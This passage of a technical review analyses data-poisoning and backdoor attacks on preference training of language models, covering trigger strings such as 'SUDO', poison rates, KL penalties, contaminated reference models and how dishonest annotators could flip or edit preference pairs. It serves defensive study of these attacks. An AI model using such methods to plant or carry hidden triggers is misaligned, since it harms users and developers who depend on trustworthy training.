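Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't inherently more resistant and that the effect of size differs between families. Their insertion attack results fit this conclusion. Qwen-2.5 became far more vulnerable between 7B and 14B, then less so at 32B. Llama-2 went from highly vulnerable at 7B to fairly resistant at 13B, whereas Qwen-1.5 became more vulnerable with size. Testing only one of these families would therefore have led to a wrong conclusion about size in general.

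The quality attack shows a much steadier pattern. Damage rose with model size in all six families, and at every step for Qwen-2.5. Part of this rise may come from how Fu and colleagues measured damage. They subtracted the poisoned model's score from a clean model's, and a larger clean model may score higher, which leaves more room for a drop. Even so, these results give no reason to expect larger policies to be safer.

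### Why the insertion results are so irregular

The trigger probably explains much of the irregularity. "What do you think?" fits almost any prompt, so a model can easily miss it as a signal. When Fu and colleagues tried other triggers for the Tesla attack, mentions by Llama-3-8B rose by 5.6 points with "What do you think?", 93.6 with "energy saving mode" and 96.6 with "SUDO". For Qwen-1.5-14B, the increase was 64.8 points with the original trigger and 99.4 with "SUDO". The gap between the two models was therefore 59.2 points with the original trigger but only 2.8 with "SUDO".

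So the main insertion results may partly measure whether each model happened to learn a weak signal in one short run. Scores near the threshold for learning a signal tend to be either very high or very low. Llama-2-7B scored above 94 for Trump and Starbucks but only 4.3 for Tesla, and averaging scores like these produces large differences between model sizes.

Llama-2-13B seems to have failed in a different way. The Starbucks attack raised mentions by 25 points with the trigger and about 16 without it, so the model had learned some of the planted behaviour but not when to use it. Fu and colleagues don't subtract mentions without the trigger but report them in a separate stealth score, so the model's low average doesn't mean the poison had no effect.

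The training settings may also have favoured some model sizes. Fu and colleagues list the same DPO learning rate and LoRA rank for every model, although the best learning rate often changes with size. A commercial developer would tune these settings for each model, and the tuned models might rank differently.

PoisonBench also tested whether a backdoor would spread to triggers that never appeared in training. Fu and colleagues put "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" in poisoned prompts and the years 2022 and 2023 in clean ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned years. It stayed low for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data, at 28 and 32. Qwen-1.5-14B's score fell further, to about 19 for each year from 2024 to 2027. Blocking the exact wording of the poisoned pairs would therefore not have removed the backdoor.

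### What the log-linear relationship implies

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the frequency $f$ of the planted name fits

$$\log f = ar + b,$$

where $r$ is the poison rate as a fraction and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and target. They ran this test on three models with two targets each. The fit was close in most cases, with $R^2$ between 0.89 and 0.99 in five of the six and 0.71 in the other.

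The equation suggests that a tiny amount of poison changes a model's behaviour very little, although they take it to mean that the change can be substantial. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, $a$ is about 143, so one extra percentage point of poison multiplies mentions by $e^{1.43}$, or about 4.2. But 0.1% poison multiplies them by only 1.15, and since the clean model almost never mentions Tesla, nobody would notice. Across all six fits, 0.1% poison increases mentions by 6% to 20% of their starting level.

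The formula also can't hold at all poison rates, because for Trump on Llama-3-8B it gives a mention frequency of 189% at a 3% poison rate. The true curve must level off as mentions approach 100%, so it can have the same S-shape as the simple model of PPO, with little effect at first, then a steep rise, then saturation. A benchmark that tests every model at 3% would measure some before the steep rise and others after it.

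### Which preference algorithm resists best

In a smaller comparison on Llama-2-7B, Fu and colleagues attacked helpfulness and harmlessness under five preference algorithms. DPO lost an average of 30.0 points of quality after the trigger. SimPO, which uses no reference model, lost 27.6, and SLiC-HF, which stops widening the gap between replies once the chosen one leads by a set margin, lost 28.4. rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, lost 28.6. IPO lost the least, at 22.7.

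The IPO result fits the idea that DPO's unlimited margins make it fragile. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO resists the attack because it overfits less. But without the trigger, the IPO model's helpfulness score differed from the clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for the DPO model. IPO therefore changed the model's ordinary behaviour more, which makes its lower attack score harder to interpret as robustness.

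The remaining differences are small, with no error bars. Fu and colleagues describe rDPO as more vulnerable, but its average was slightly lower than DPO's. Still, rDPO gave little protection, even though it was built to tolerate wrong labels. It is designed for random errors, while a trigger attack makes every label on triggered prompts wrong in the same direction.

### Larger models in supervised fine-tuning

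Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested larger policies with more careful statistics in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, but they used supervised fine-tuning. They trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5B to 72B parameters, for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned.

They used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. After each epoch, they scored the behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score the model had before fine-tuning, to measure what it had learned from the poison.

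Larger models generally learned more. In a regression on the logarithm of model size, the coefficient after five epochs was 0.063 for harmful answers and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on harmful answers and 0.09 higher on political bias. The coefficient for the code backdoor was 0.024, which was not significant (p = 0.13).

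The weakest result is for the only attack with a trigger, the kind most preference-poisoning studies use. It became significant from the second epoch onwards when Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma-2, the one family in which larger models seemed to learn less from poison. They suggest that Gemma-2's training by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may explain the exception. Another possible explanation is that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable.

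In PoisonBench, the 9B Gemma-2 model was slightly less vulnerable to insertion than the 2B model but lost more quality. Larger Gemma-2 models were therefore not protected as consistently under DPO as they were in supervised fine-tuning.

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned commercial models through OpenAI's interface. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias, and most of the GPT models failed to learn the code backdoor. These are the only results here from production-scale policies. They show that small amounts of poison can change such a model when the attacker's text goes directly into supervised training, but they don't show how the model would behave if the attacker could alter only preference comparisons.

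In PPO, the policy has to produce the attacker's behaviour before a reward model can reinforce it, a step that neither PoisonBench nor Bowen and colleagues tested. A larger policy might detect a trigger more quickly, which would help the attack, but it might also be better at refusing. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, every PPO attack failed on the smallest policy, Qwen3 1.7B, while larger policies kept a backdoor from SFT when the reward model was also poisoned. This suggests that larger policies could be easier to attack with PPO once the behaviour is present, but the evidence comes from a few models with 8B parameters or fewer.

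### Does the share of poison matter, or the number of pairs?

Experiments and production training may differ most in the amount of data. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, 5% poison was 2,127 of 42,537 pairs. The same number of pairs would be 0.15% of the 1.4 million comparisons in the *Llama 2* report, and poisoning 5% of that dataset would take about 71,000 pairs.

If each annotator labels 1,000 comparisons, an attack that requires 2,127 poisoned pairs takes two or three dishonest annotators, and one that requires 71,000 takes about seventy. Collecting more data protects a developer if the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the dataset. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, more data gives no protection, and each additional annotator or public source gives an attacker another opportunity.

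Whether scale changes the result probably depends on the attack. Without a trigger, clean pairs directly offset poisoned ones, so the proportion of poisoned pairs should determine what the model learns. With an artificial trigger, clean pairs can counter the backdoor only by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests in general, so the number of triggered pairs should matter more than their proportion.

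The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data, comes from pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained models with 600M to 13B parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. It added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, even though the 13B model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model.

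The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to preference training. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

However, for every poisoned example, that experiment included exactly one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. These refusals were the data that most directly opposed the backdoor. The rest of the clean data was harmless instructions, so a hundred times more clean data didn't mean a hundred times more refusals. In HH-RLHF's harmless subset, by contrast, nearly all the clean pairs teach the model which replies are safer. Enlarging that dataset would add more data that opposes the backdoor, and an attacker might then need more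 poison.

The training signal also differs, because pretraining and SFT make the attacker's text itself more probable, while a preference pair only ranks it above another reply. The researchers didn't test preference training, and they say their work doesn't show whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. When they continued pretraining on clean data, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly.

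### An accidental comparison in preference data

Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models provide a rough test of whether the share of poisoned pairs in a dataset matters more than their number. In their main HH-RLHF runs, they added 2,000 poisoned pairs, or 4.6% of the original data. In a side experiment on SHP, which has 349,000 pairs, they also added 2,000 pairs, or about 0.6%, with the same mix of planted praise, criticism and contrast. They intended this to test the effect of using less poison on SHP, but it also allows a comparison of equal numbers of poisoned pairs in datasets of very different sizes.

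The poison worked better in the smaller dataset, HH-RLHF, where it raised the share of cases in which the reward model preferred the planted reply to the original chosen one from 22.2% to 87.8%. On SHP, the share rose from 64.7% to 78.7%. The clean SHP model had less room to change, but the poison closed only about 40% of the gap to 100%, compared with 84% on HH-RLHF. If the number of pairs alone decided the outcome, these two percentages should have been closer.

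This is weak evidence that the poisoned share of the data matters, because the datasets also differ in content (SHP consists of Reddit answers, HH-RLHF of short assistant dialogues) and the attack has no trigger. It does fit the expectation that clean data dilutes untriggered poison. Halving the poison on HH-RLHF to 1,000 pairs lowered the average only to 86.2%, so the main attack on that dataset used more poisoned pairs than it needed.

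Rando and Tramèr think the success of trigger attacks on PPO depends more on the poisoned share of the data than on the amount, because two epochs at 3% poisoning worked less well than one at 5%. But the reward models in those runs had learned the trigger to different degrees. A clearer test would keep the 2,127 triggered pairs fixed and increase the clean data from 40,000 pairs to 400,000 or more. One version would add harmlessness pairs and another would add unrelated helpfulness pairs, to show whether only directly opposing data dilutes the backdoor.

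The result would also depend on how many prompts PPO uses. In the simple model of PPO, the policy needs a certain number of triggered prompts, however many clean ones come between them. The model therefore predicts that the number of poisoned pairs matters, rather than their share of the data, if training visits every prompt. But a developer may run PPO on far fewer prompts than the reward model saw. If PPO used 100,000 prompts drawn at random from 1.4 million comparisons, only about 150 of the 2,127 triggered prompts would be included. The reward model would have trained on every poisoned pair, but the policy would have had about a fourteenth as many chances to be rewarded for the poisoned behavior. DPO on the full dataset would train the policy on every poisoned pair.

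## How the KL penalty and the reference model change the result

Dataset size affects how often poisoned prompts come up in training, and the KL penalty affects how far they can move the policy from the reference model. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a modest change in the coefficient $\beta$ can determine whether a poisoned reply stays rare or becomes dominant. Real training runs often stop well short of that optimum, so $\beta$ can have a much smaller effect in an experiment than it would at the optimum.

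### One poisoned reply under three penalties

Suppose the reference model gives the padlock instructions 2% of the time when a trigger is present, and a poisoned reward model scores them 0.5 above any other reply. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of giving them by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. The last column shows the KL divergence from the reference model on these prompts, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

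| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Optimal probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 75% | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.8% | 3.9 |

The reward gap and $\beta$ affect the result only through their ratio, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the gap. The instructions appear in 50% of replies when $\beta$ is about 0.13. If the reference model wrote them once in a thousand replies instead of once in fifty, $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.07. Making the behaviour twenty times rarer in the reference model therefore gives surprisingly little protection at the optimum.

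A strong penalty also weakens the effect of honest preferences. Suppose the reference model refuses 60% of ordinary harmful requests, and the reward model correctly scores refusals 0.5 higher than compliance. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy refuses 80% of them, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it refuses 99.6%. A developer who wants reliable refusals would choose 0.1, the setting at which the poisoned reply reaches 75%.

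### Why a short run can stop far from the optimum

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the penalty is zero at first and exerts no pull. The simple two-reply model of PPO can include this. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of the harmful reply, $\ell_0$ their starting value, and $p$ the reply's current probability. On average, each triggered prompt then raises $\ell$ by

$$\eta\,p(1-p)\,\big[\Delta - \beta(\ell-\ell_0)\big],$$

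where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $\eta$ the learning rate. The bracket starts at $\Delta$ whatever the value of $\beta$, and shrinks to zero at the optimum. Early progress is slow because $p$ is small, and the penalty has little to do with it.

With no penalty, taking the policy from 2% to 5% uses more than half of the prompts needed to take it from 2% to 50%. A penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ increases the number of prompts needed to reach 5% by about 4%, and $\beta = 0.1$ increases it by about 9%. If runs with these two settings stopped at 5%, they would show almost no difference, although their optima are 99.8% and 75%. They would also look the same as a run with $\beta = 0.5$, whose optimum is about 5%.

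If the KL penalty has stopped the policy from moving further from the reference model, another epoch of training should change little. In the poisoning experiments, extra epochs usually strengthened the attack under both PPO and DPO, so the penalty probably wasn't what limited these attacks. A production run with the same $\beta$ but more updates could therefore end with a stronger backdoor.

### The beta sweep under DPO

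Pathmanathan and colleagues varied $\beta$ while training Llama 2 7B with DPO at poison rates of 4% and 5%. Lower values gave stronger backdoors, which they attribute to the policy being freer to move away from the reference model. Most of their other experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, so their threshold of 4–5% for random poison applies to that setting. The threshold might be lower with a smaller $\beta$.

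GPT-4's direct ratings of the poisoned model's replies showed the same trend as the gap in clean-reward scores. This makes it less likely that the gap widened merely because a lower $\beta$ made the ordinary replies safer.

DPO's loss on a single label has no finite optimum at any $\beta$, but a lower $\beta$ keeps a poisoned pair influencing the policy for longer. Suppose that training on a flipped pair has raised the log-probability of the harmful reply by 20, relative to the safe reply and to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the margin is 10 and the pair's weight in the gradient is about 0.00005, so it has almost stopped influencing the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is 0.12, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it is 0.27.

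$\beta$ also multiplies the whole gradient, which has an opposing effect. Under plain gradient descent, a lower $\beta$ would mean smaller steps, which could weaken the backdoor in a short run. Pathmanathan and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so largely cancels a constant factor such as $\beta$. The direction of their result should hold for other optimisers that rescale gradients this way, but is less certain for those that don't.

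*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies an attack in which users plant false knowledge in a model through their feedback on its replies. The attack first worked under KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad. The researchers then repeated it with DPO on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The planted content appeared in 5% of open-ended replies, an effect they call comparable to the KTO result. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from optimising relative preferences against a reference policy, not from one particular loss.

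The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because both losses use a reference model. The natural control would be a method without one. Fu and colleagues provided something close to this control when they found that SimPO, which has no reference model, lost nearly as much quality to a trigger attack as DPO did. Poisoning can therefore work without a reference model, although when there is one, how tightly training ties the model to it can still affect how far the poison spreads.

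There appears to be no comparable sweep for PPO or GRPO. Rando and Tramèr tuned their KL coefficient to avoid useless text, but they don't report how this changed the backdoor. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a backdoor using GRPO with no KL term in the objective. They trained released chat models for five epochs, with poison making up about 2% of the data on average, and the attack succeeded on every model. This shows that a backdoor can take hold without a KL penalty, but not how much a penalty would have helped, because they report no matching run with one.

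A sweep of $\beta$ under PPO might also look different from the one under DPO. PPO applies the penalty to replies the policy samples, so lowering $\beta$ won't make the harmful reply more likely if the policy never samples it. Lowering $\beta$ should have the largest effect where the behaviour is already common enough to be sampled but the penalty is strong enough to suppress it.

### Why the same beta can mean different things

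Readers can't match a developer's $\beta$ directly to an experiment's, because a value of $\beta$ has no fixed meaning outside its own pipeline.

Reward scale is the most obvious problem. If the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and a developer divides them by 5 before PPO, the gap of 0.5 becomes 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the padlock instructions then settle at 5% instead of 75%. The guide in PaddleNLP's *RLHF*, an open-source toolkit whose PPO code follows Safe-RLHF, lists reward normalisation as a common way to stabilise training. The two main PPO studies also build on Safe-RLHF, so the interpretation of their KL coefficients depends on whether they normalised rewards.

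GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of replies to the same prompt. If one reply in eight shows the planted behaviour and the other seven score equally, that reply's advantage is the same whether the reward gap is 0.5 or 5. A weak poisoned preference can then push the policy as hard as a strong one. In practice, other differences between the replies add to the standard deviation, so a weak preference still has less effect. However, the relationship between reward gap and $\beta$ in the formula no longer holds.

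Implementations also differ in whether they sum the KL penalty over a reply's tokens or average it. Summing gives the penalty for the whole reply, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The clean policy trained by Wang and colleagues wrote replies of about 63 tokens, and at that length the two penalties differ by a factor of about 63. Averaging also weakens the penalty more for long replies than for short ones, which would matter for an attack that targets reply length.

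Values of $\beta$ also can't be compared directly between DPO variants. Length-normalised DPO divides each reply's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens before multiplying by $\beta$. For replies of 100 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 in that loss acts like 0.05 in the standard one, so the penalties are equally strong despite the hundredfold difference in $\beta$.

The KL penalty isn't always the only restraint on the policy. The pretraining-text term in Rando and Tramèr's objective discourages some changes even if $\beta$ is zero. PPO and GRPO also clip each update, which slows the policy's movement but doesn't tie it to the reference model. Two runs with the same $\beta$ but different additional restraints could end up at quite different distances from the reference model.

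### Measuring the distance directly

The KL divergence at the end of training is a better basis for comparison. To estimate it, researchers sample replies from the trained policy, compute each reply's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, and average the difference. The result doesn't depend on how they scaled the rewards or wrote the penalty, as long as they sum the log-probabilities over each whole reply.

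This measure also covers methods that have no $\beta$. If a policy learns to reproduce exactly what best-of-$N$ selects, the average logarithm of the factor by which selection changes each reply's probability gives the distance it has moved:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 32$ this is 2.5 nats, close to the distance in the example with $\beta = 0.1$. Three perfect rounds would give about 9.4 nats. The policies trained by Baumgärtner and colleagues probably moved less, because the planted mentions increased more slowly than they would with perfect learning. But best-of-32 may still have allowed a much larger shift than one epoch of PPO, which would help explain why the planted mentions became dominant in that study while a backdoor barely appeared in the PPO study. Measuring the distances in both studies would test this explanation.

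The average KL divergence over all prompts can hide a backdoor, however. A policy can go from writing a harmful reply 2% of the time to writing it every time with a KL divergence of at most $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, on the prompts where this happens. If the trigger appears in 5% of prompts, this adds only about 0.2 nats to the overall average, and if it appears in 0.5%, about 0.02. Ordinary training could easily move the average by more than that, so a developer who monitors it would see nothing unusual.

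Poisoning studies should therefore report the policy's distance from its reference model separately for prompts with and without the trigger. If they find no backdoor, researchers could then tell whether the policy barely moved on triggered prompts or moved a long way in some harmless direction. For example, a policy that answers everything with "Sorry, what?" may be far from its reference model without having learned anything the attacker wanted.

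### Settings in the experiments and in production

The best-of-N and GRPO poisoning studies have no KL penalty term, while Pathmanathan and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ and Sanderson and colleagues use $\beta = 0.3$. Rando and Tramèr, who report the best-known threshold for PPO, don't state their final coefficient.

At least one recent recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), has dropped the KL penalty. GSPO is a 2025 variant of GRPO that calculates its corrections for whole replies instead of single tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open-source training library, includes a configuration for reproducing the GSPO paper that sets the KL coefficient to zero.

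If other developers train this way, the experiments with strong penalties are a poor guide to their systems. With $\beta$ at zero, a policy maximizes the objective by producing only the highest-scoring replies. Even a tiny reward advantage would eventually raise a poisoned reply's probability from 2% to 100%, as long as the policy kept sampling it and training continued. Whether the poisoning succeeds then depends on how rarely the starting model writes the reply, how many updates the model gets, and whether the reward favours the reply in the first place.

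Removing the KL penalty doesn't necessarily make a pipeline easier to poison, since developers who drop it may use a different kind of reward. A model trained with the library's GSPO setting might still have a preference stage that uses DPO and a reference model. A production system can have several stages with different penalties, and an attacker who poisons the preference pairs is limited only by the penalties in the stages that use those pairs.

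A developer's KL coefficient alone would not be enough to tell which experiment its pipeline resembles. The developer would also need to report the reward scale and the form of the penalty, or could instead report the trained model's measured distance from the reference model.

### When the reference model has seen the poison

All of this assumes a clean reference model. In Rando and Tramèr's main experiments, the SFT data was poisoned too, so the penalty held the policy close to a model that might already have learned some of the attacker's behaviour.

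A contaminated reference can matter more than the choice of $\beta$. Suppose poisoned SFT raises the reference model's probability of giving the padlock instructions on triggered prompts from 2% to 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the same poisoned reward as before, their optimal probability is about 40%, compared with 5% for a clean reference. The same $\beta$ restrains the backdoor less because the reference model already produces the instructions more often.

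A larger $\beta$ limits poison that enters through the reward, but it also preserves poison already in the reference model. Suppose the developer notices the problem, trains a clean reward model that scores the instructions 0.5 lower than other replies, and runs PPO from the contaminated model. The optimal policy still gives the instructions 8% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, compared with about 0.2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

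The clean PPO runs by Sanderson and colleagues don't test how the KL penalty affects responses to triggered prompts. The trigger never appeared in those runs, so neither the reward nor the penalty acted directly on such prompts.

It is unclear how contaminated Rando and Tramèr's reference model was. The backdoor didn't show up after SFT alone, but if they tested for it with greedy decoding, as they did after PPO, they could have missed a rise in harmful replies from 1% to 20%. A rise like that would give PPO far more harmful replies to reward.

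They say in a footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but they report no results from such a run and don't say what poison rate it needed. The footnote is good reason to think contamination wasn't essential, but it doesn't show that the 5% threshold would stay the same.

Wang and colleagues provide separate evidence that a backdoor can survive PPO when the reference model is clean. In their experiment with the "How" trigger, the reward model scored the longer reply higher in 65% of triggered pairs, up from 33%, while the share for other prompts hardly changed. After PPO, answers to "How" questions were 24% longer than the clean policy's, and answers to other prompts were 14% longer.

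The backdoor therefore worked, but it was not confined to prompts with the trigger, because PPO spread the preference for longer answers to prompts on which the reward model had barely changed. Flipping the same share of labels at random among suitable pairs made the triggered answers only 3% longer. The result supports the claim that poison can take effect despite a clean reference model, but length is an easy target, so it does not support the narrower claim that a jailbreak backdoor can do so.

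The closest test on jailbreaks suggests the opposite, since the PPO attack by Sanderson and colleagues had almost no effect when the SFT data was clean. Their strong KL penalty may partly explain this. In the padlock example, with a coefficient of 0.3, the instructions would rise from 2% to only about 10% if the reward gap were 0.5, but to 94% if it were 2. Repeating their run with a lower coefficient would show whether the clean reference model or the penalty limited the attack.

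This kind of contamination could realistically happen outside the laboratory. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that developers often use the same preference pairs for SFT and for the reward model, so one poisoned dataset can corrupt both. A developer who can't retrain the starting policy could compute the KL penalty against a different model trained on trusted data. In the example, a clean reference and $\beta = 0.5$ give an optimum of 5% even if the policy starts at 20%, though a short run might again stop before the policy reaches that optimum.

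## Fixed comparison datasets and data from the model being trained

The KL penalty limits how far training can move a policy, and an attacker's labels also have to concern replies that the policy might write. Most poisoning experiments compare replies from other, older models. Developers who have described their pipelines instead kept collecting comparisons during training, using replies from recent versions of the model itself. This could leave an attacker with few harmful replies to label, because a well-trained model rarely writes them. But repeated collection could also let a small poisoned preference grow from one round to the next.

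### Where the replies come from

The best-known jailbreak experiments use the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected them. About 42,000 came from a 52B model that had received no RLHF and behaved much like a plain language model prompted with examples of good conversations, and about 2,000 more came from models that used best-of-N sampling. The 22,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected from RLHF models, which it updated roughly weekly for about five weeks, cover only helpfulness.

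Rando and Tramèr poisoned comparisons between replies from the model without RLHF, which probably wrote harmful replies much more often than a finished assistant would. Anthropic made such replies even more common by instructing annotators to provoke the model, pick the more harmful of its two replies and continue the conversation from there.

The mismatch may also have made PPO less stable. Bai and colleagues found smaller policies harder to train, probably because their outputs differed from the 52B model's replies in the reward model's training data. Rando and Tramèr's policies had 7B and 13B parameters, so the same mismatch could have contributed to stock answers such as "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr suggest that collecting preference data repeatedly might have helped, because people would have rated such answers poorly.

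For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. They collected new comparisons with the latest model before each round, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on replies unlike those it was trained on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also from Meta, describes six rounds. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that this process is slow and expensive, which helps explain why poisoning researchers rely on public data. The Llama 3 report dates from July 2024, so it may not reflect how developers train current models.

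Old public data can still enter such a pipeline. Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model on its own safety comparisons and all of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. Someone who had tampered with HH-RLHF before Meta downloaded it could have poisoned the reward model's training data without working as a Meta annotator.

### Sampling, preference pairs and repeated collection

Papers use "online" and "on-policy" for several features of a pipeline. In on-policy sampling, the policy learns from replies it generates during training. PPO always works this way, even when its reward model was trained on old comparisons. On-policy preference pairs compare replies from the model being trained or a recent version of it. In repeated collection, people compare a new batch of replies after each update. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls this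 iterative RLHF, to distinguish it from updating the policy after every comparison.

| Work | Does the policy learn from its own samples? | Source of the compared replies | New comparisons between rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Yes, with PPO | An older 52B model | No |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Yes, with best-of-32 | Reddit users or older models, plus planted replies | No |
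| Pathmanathan and colleagues | No, DPO only | An older 52B model | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes, with PPO | Anthropic's recent models | Yes, roughly weekly |
| Touvron and colleagues | Yes, with best-of-N and later PPO | Recent Llama 2 versions, plus public datasets | Yes, in weekly batches |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Partly, with best-of-N before DPO | Recent Llama 3 models | Yes, over six rounds |

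In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the policy writes new replies during PPO, but no annotator judges them. An attacker therefore can't adapt to the policy's new behaviour, and honest annotators can't correct it. The experiment differs from Anthropic's pipeline in this respect.

The difference is larger for DPO. Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better. Meta then trained with DPO mainly on the newest comparisons, so that the data matched what the current model would write. The main DPO poisoning experiments used old replies from other models, so the poisoning thresholds they found may not apply to DPO as Meta used it.

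### How fresh replies could starve an attacker

An annotator who can only rank replies has to wait for the model to write a harmful one. If each reply is harmful with probability $h$, independently of the other, the share of two-reply comparisons with at least one harmful reply is

$$1-(1-h)^2.$$

For $h = 30\%$ this is 51%, and for $h = 1\%$ it is 2%.

To reverse a preference for safety, the attacker also needs a safe reply to reject. If a share $h$ of replies is harmful, the share of comparisons with exactly one harmful reply is $2h(1-h)$, which is 42% when $h = 30\%$ and 2% when $h = 1\%$. Rando and Tramèr altered 2,127 pairs at a 5% poisoning rate. To find that many pairs with exactly one harmful reply, attackers would have to see about 5,100 comparisons when $h = 30\%$ and about 107,000 when $h = 1\%$. These estimates are rough because Rando and Tramèr flipped random pairs, some of which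 probably had no clearly harmful reply.

In practice, the two replies aren't independent, because some prompts draw harmful answers much more often than others. In Meta's safety data for Llama 2, both replies were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and annotators preferred a safe reply to an unsafe one in 18%. Overall, 44% of replies were unsafe, so if the replies in each pair had been independent, about 49% of pairs would have contained one safe and one unsafe reply. The 18% figure understates the share of these mixed pairs, because Touvron and colleagues excluded those in which the annotator preferred the unsafe reply, but correlation probably explains most of the gap.

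Those figures also show that fresh data can still contain many unsafe replies for an attacker to exploit. More than half of the pairs contained one, probably because Meta had told annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts. However, the figures combine all the batches, and later models may have written far fewer unsafe replies.

Comparing replies from different models can restore the supply of pairs in which only one reply is harmful. For Llama 3, Meta showed annotators replies from two different models. Anthropic deployed several model versions at once, partly to keep the data varied. If an older model writes harmful replies 30% of the time and a newer one 1% of the time, about 30% of comparisons between them will contain exactly one harmful reply.

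Meta also let Llama 3 annotators edit the chosen reply, and ranked the edited version above both originals. An attacker who can edit replies can add harmful text that the model didn't write. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an extra term in the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen reply. If edited replies reached the DPO stage, poisoned text could affect the policy much as it does in SFT.

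A shortage of harmful replies affects honest annotators too. Suppose that 1% of annotators are attackers and that their prompts produce a mixed pair half the time. If honest annotators see a mixed pair in 42% of their comparisons, attackers supply about 1.2% of all mixed pairs. If honest annotators see one in only 2%, attackers supply about 20%. Making the model safer can increase the poison rate among the pairs that teach it to tell safe replies from harmful ones. The effect would be smaller if honest annotators also looked for prompts that provoke harm, as Anthropic and Meta asked their annotators to do.

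The two replies in a fresh pair also tend to be closer in quality. Anthropic's final reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the replies came from the model without RLHF, 70% when they came from the best-of-N models and 67% when they came from the RLHF models. An attacker who wants pairs with a wide quality gap, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did, would probably find fewer of them. But annotators can exaggerate a small gap in their ratings. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen reply "better" or "significantly better". If attackers always gave one of these ratings and Meta discarded half of the honest pairs, a poison rate of 1% would become about 2%.

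### Whether reinforcement learning reuses the poisoned prompts

Rando and Tramèr assumed, based on Bai and colleagues, that PPO reuses the reward model's prompts. Bai and colleagues did reuse 137,000 of them, but they also added 369,000 prompts written by a language model, so the reused prompts made up only 27% of the total. If the new prompts contained no triggers, a 5% share of triggered prompts among the reused ones would fall to about 1.4% of the total.

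In the simple model of PPO, this dilution would make little difference as long as training still reached every triggered prompt. The generated prompts might have contained more triggers, because the language model wrote them after seeing about ten human queries as examples. If 5% of the available queries contained a trigger, 40% of random sets of ten would include at least one, and the language model might copy it. But Anthropic chose high-quality queries as examples, which might have excluded queries with an odd string such as "SUDO".

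In the best-of-N stage of Llama 3's pipeline, Meta reused prompts from its human annotation. It typically sampled 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, used the reward model to select the best one, and added that reply to the SFT data. If 1% of the replies to a triggered prompt were harmful, 10 samples would include at least one harmful reply about 10% of the time, and 30 samples about 26%. A poisoned reward model could then select that reply as a training example for the next model.

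If reinforcement learning used separate prompts from the reward model's training, the policy would never be trained on the trigger, and it probably wouldn't learn the backdoor from the reward model alone. In Rando and Tramèr's murder experiment, the policy mostly followed the trigger only on the topic where it had appeared during PPO, although the reward model's reversal extended to other topics. They didn't run PPO with separate prompts, so this is an inference.

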